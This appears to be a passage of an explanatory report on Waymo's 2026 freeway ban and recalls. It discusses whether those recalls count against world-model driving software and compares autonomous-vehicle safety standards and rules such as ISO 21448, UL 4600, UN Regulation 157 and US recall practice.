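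California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways from 11 November. The order stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it still had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

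The June update didn't solve the problem, but it may have helped. Waymo has not published how far its cars drove on freeways in each period, so the incident rate per mile could have fallen or risen.

Better forecasting alone would probably not have prevented these incursions. In each of the 11 autumn incidents, the car drove into the closed lane without hitting anyone, and an accurate world model would have predicted that outcome. The car should still stay out, because a worker may step into the lane and because the closure is an order. A planner needs that rule as well as a forecast. Scene-level training might help a car recognise cones and signs in unusual arrangements, but there is no public test of this on Waymo's cars.

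The other November recall involves memory, as Cruise's bus crash did. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that happened after a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software may have lost track of the officer, or it may have kept track of the officer but treated the instruction as finished. A better memory would help only in the first case. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

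### Do Waymo's recalls count against world models?

Waymo uses the term "world model" for both part of its driving software and its simulator, and it has had several recalls. Those recalls alone don't refute the world-model approach, because another design might have failed more often in the same places. Waymo's fleet has also grown, and its recalls covered ten times as many vehicles in November 2026 as in early 2024. If each vehicle now failed half as often, the fleet would still have five times as many failures. Companies also differ in how readily they file recalls, and a recall for slight contact with a towed pickup counts the same as one for a fatal defect.

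The component that failed may also have had little to do with the world model. The flood and freeway reports attribute the failures to priorities and recognition, and neither identifies the network involved. Similarly, the crashes linked to forecasting from 2023 to 2025 don't show that world models would have done better.

The recalls count against the claim that a company with a world model can find most dangerous situations before its cars encounter them. Waymo had a powerful simulator and a recent record of construction-zone failures, yet its remedy still let cars into closed lanes. Its reports don't describe how it tested the June update, so we can't tell whether the simulator missed the problem or the engineers never simulated the relevant closures.

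### Hazards with nothing broken

The companies reported no broken sensor, brake or computer in the three forecasting crashes. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, which come from a design that is inadequate for the situation. Engineers call this subject the safety of the intended functionality.

Under the standard, developers search for triggering conditions, such as a pickup towed at an angle, that expose a weakness in the system. They classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They then have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. This work includes prediction, but the standard sets no maximum forecast error, so developers set their own targets and have to justify them.

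The towed pickup was among the unknown scenarios until a Waymo car hit it. The second car reached it a few minutes later, long before engineers could have changed the software. Cases like this are why ISO 21448 also expects developers to keep monitoring vehicles after release.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The argument has to cover prediction, among other topics, and be independently assessed. The standard also calls for developers to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal when a claim has stopped being true. For instance, a company in Zoox's position could claim that its forecasts are calibrated, then count how often vehicles stop after it gave them a 95% chance of pulling out. If they stopped in far more than one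 in 20 of those cases, the claim would be false, even if there had been no crash.

UL 4600 doesn't set that threshold or require that particular count. Both standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding.

### Rules that test the whole car

UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied since 2021 to automated lane keeping, shows how a binding rule can test a response to other drivers without testing the forecast. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

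$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second for the delay before braking. The clock starts when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane line, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. A car can pass by forecasting the cut-in early, or by making no forecast and braking quickly.

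The UN has since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. A working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote scheduled for June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. It compares the vehicle's behaviour with that of a competent and careful human driver, and has no separate limit for forecast error or calibration.

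The draft also requires manufacturers that rely on simulation to show that it is credible. The European Union already requires this in Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The credibility assessment covers five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits the purpose. These criteria would apply to a world model as much as to a conventional simulator. The regulation doesn't set a single accuracy threshold for all simulators.

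| Standard or rule | Requirement on prediction | Requirement on simulation | Requirement after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce weaknesses; no set accuracy | Justify its use as evidence | Monitor for new hazards |
| UL 4600 | Cover it in the safety case; no set accuracy | Justify its use as evidence | Track safety indicators |
| UN draft on automated driving | None separate from the vehicle's behaviour | Show credibility | Monitor and report |
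| US federal practice | None | None before launch | Report certain crashes; recall defects |

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve the driving software before launch. NHTSA acts mostly after launch. It requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, as Cruise and Zoox did, and it can investigate whether a recall worked. The recall form has a field for the cause of a defect, but of the five reports on Cruise's bus crash, the towed pickup, Zoox's first recall, the flood and the spring construction zones, only Zoox's has an entry there.

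Crash reports can't reveal every dangerous pattern. The autumn closed-lane incidents involved no collisions, so a rule that covered only crashes would have missed all 11. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes another such pattern, in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, since most of the violations came after it.

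States can impose further conditions through driving permits, and California used that power to bar Waymo's cars from freeways while still allowing them on city streets. Waymo will find it hard to show by driving that a new fix works. The autumn incidents happened about once every four days. With the same amount of freeway driving, Waymo would need about 110 days without an incursion to be 95% confident that it had cut the rate by nine-tenths. In practice it would need longer, because several cars sometimes enter the same closure. The California order also covers testing, so road evidence would have to come from other states, where Waymo has also paused its freeway driving. Until it resumes there, the company has to rely on closed tracks and simulation.
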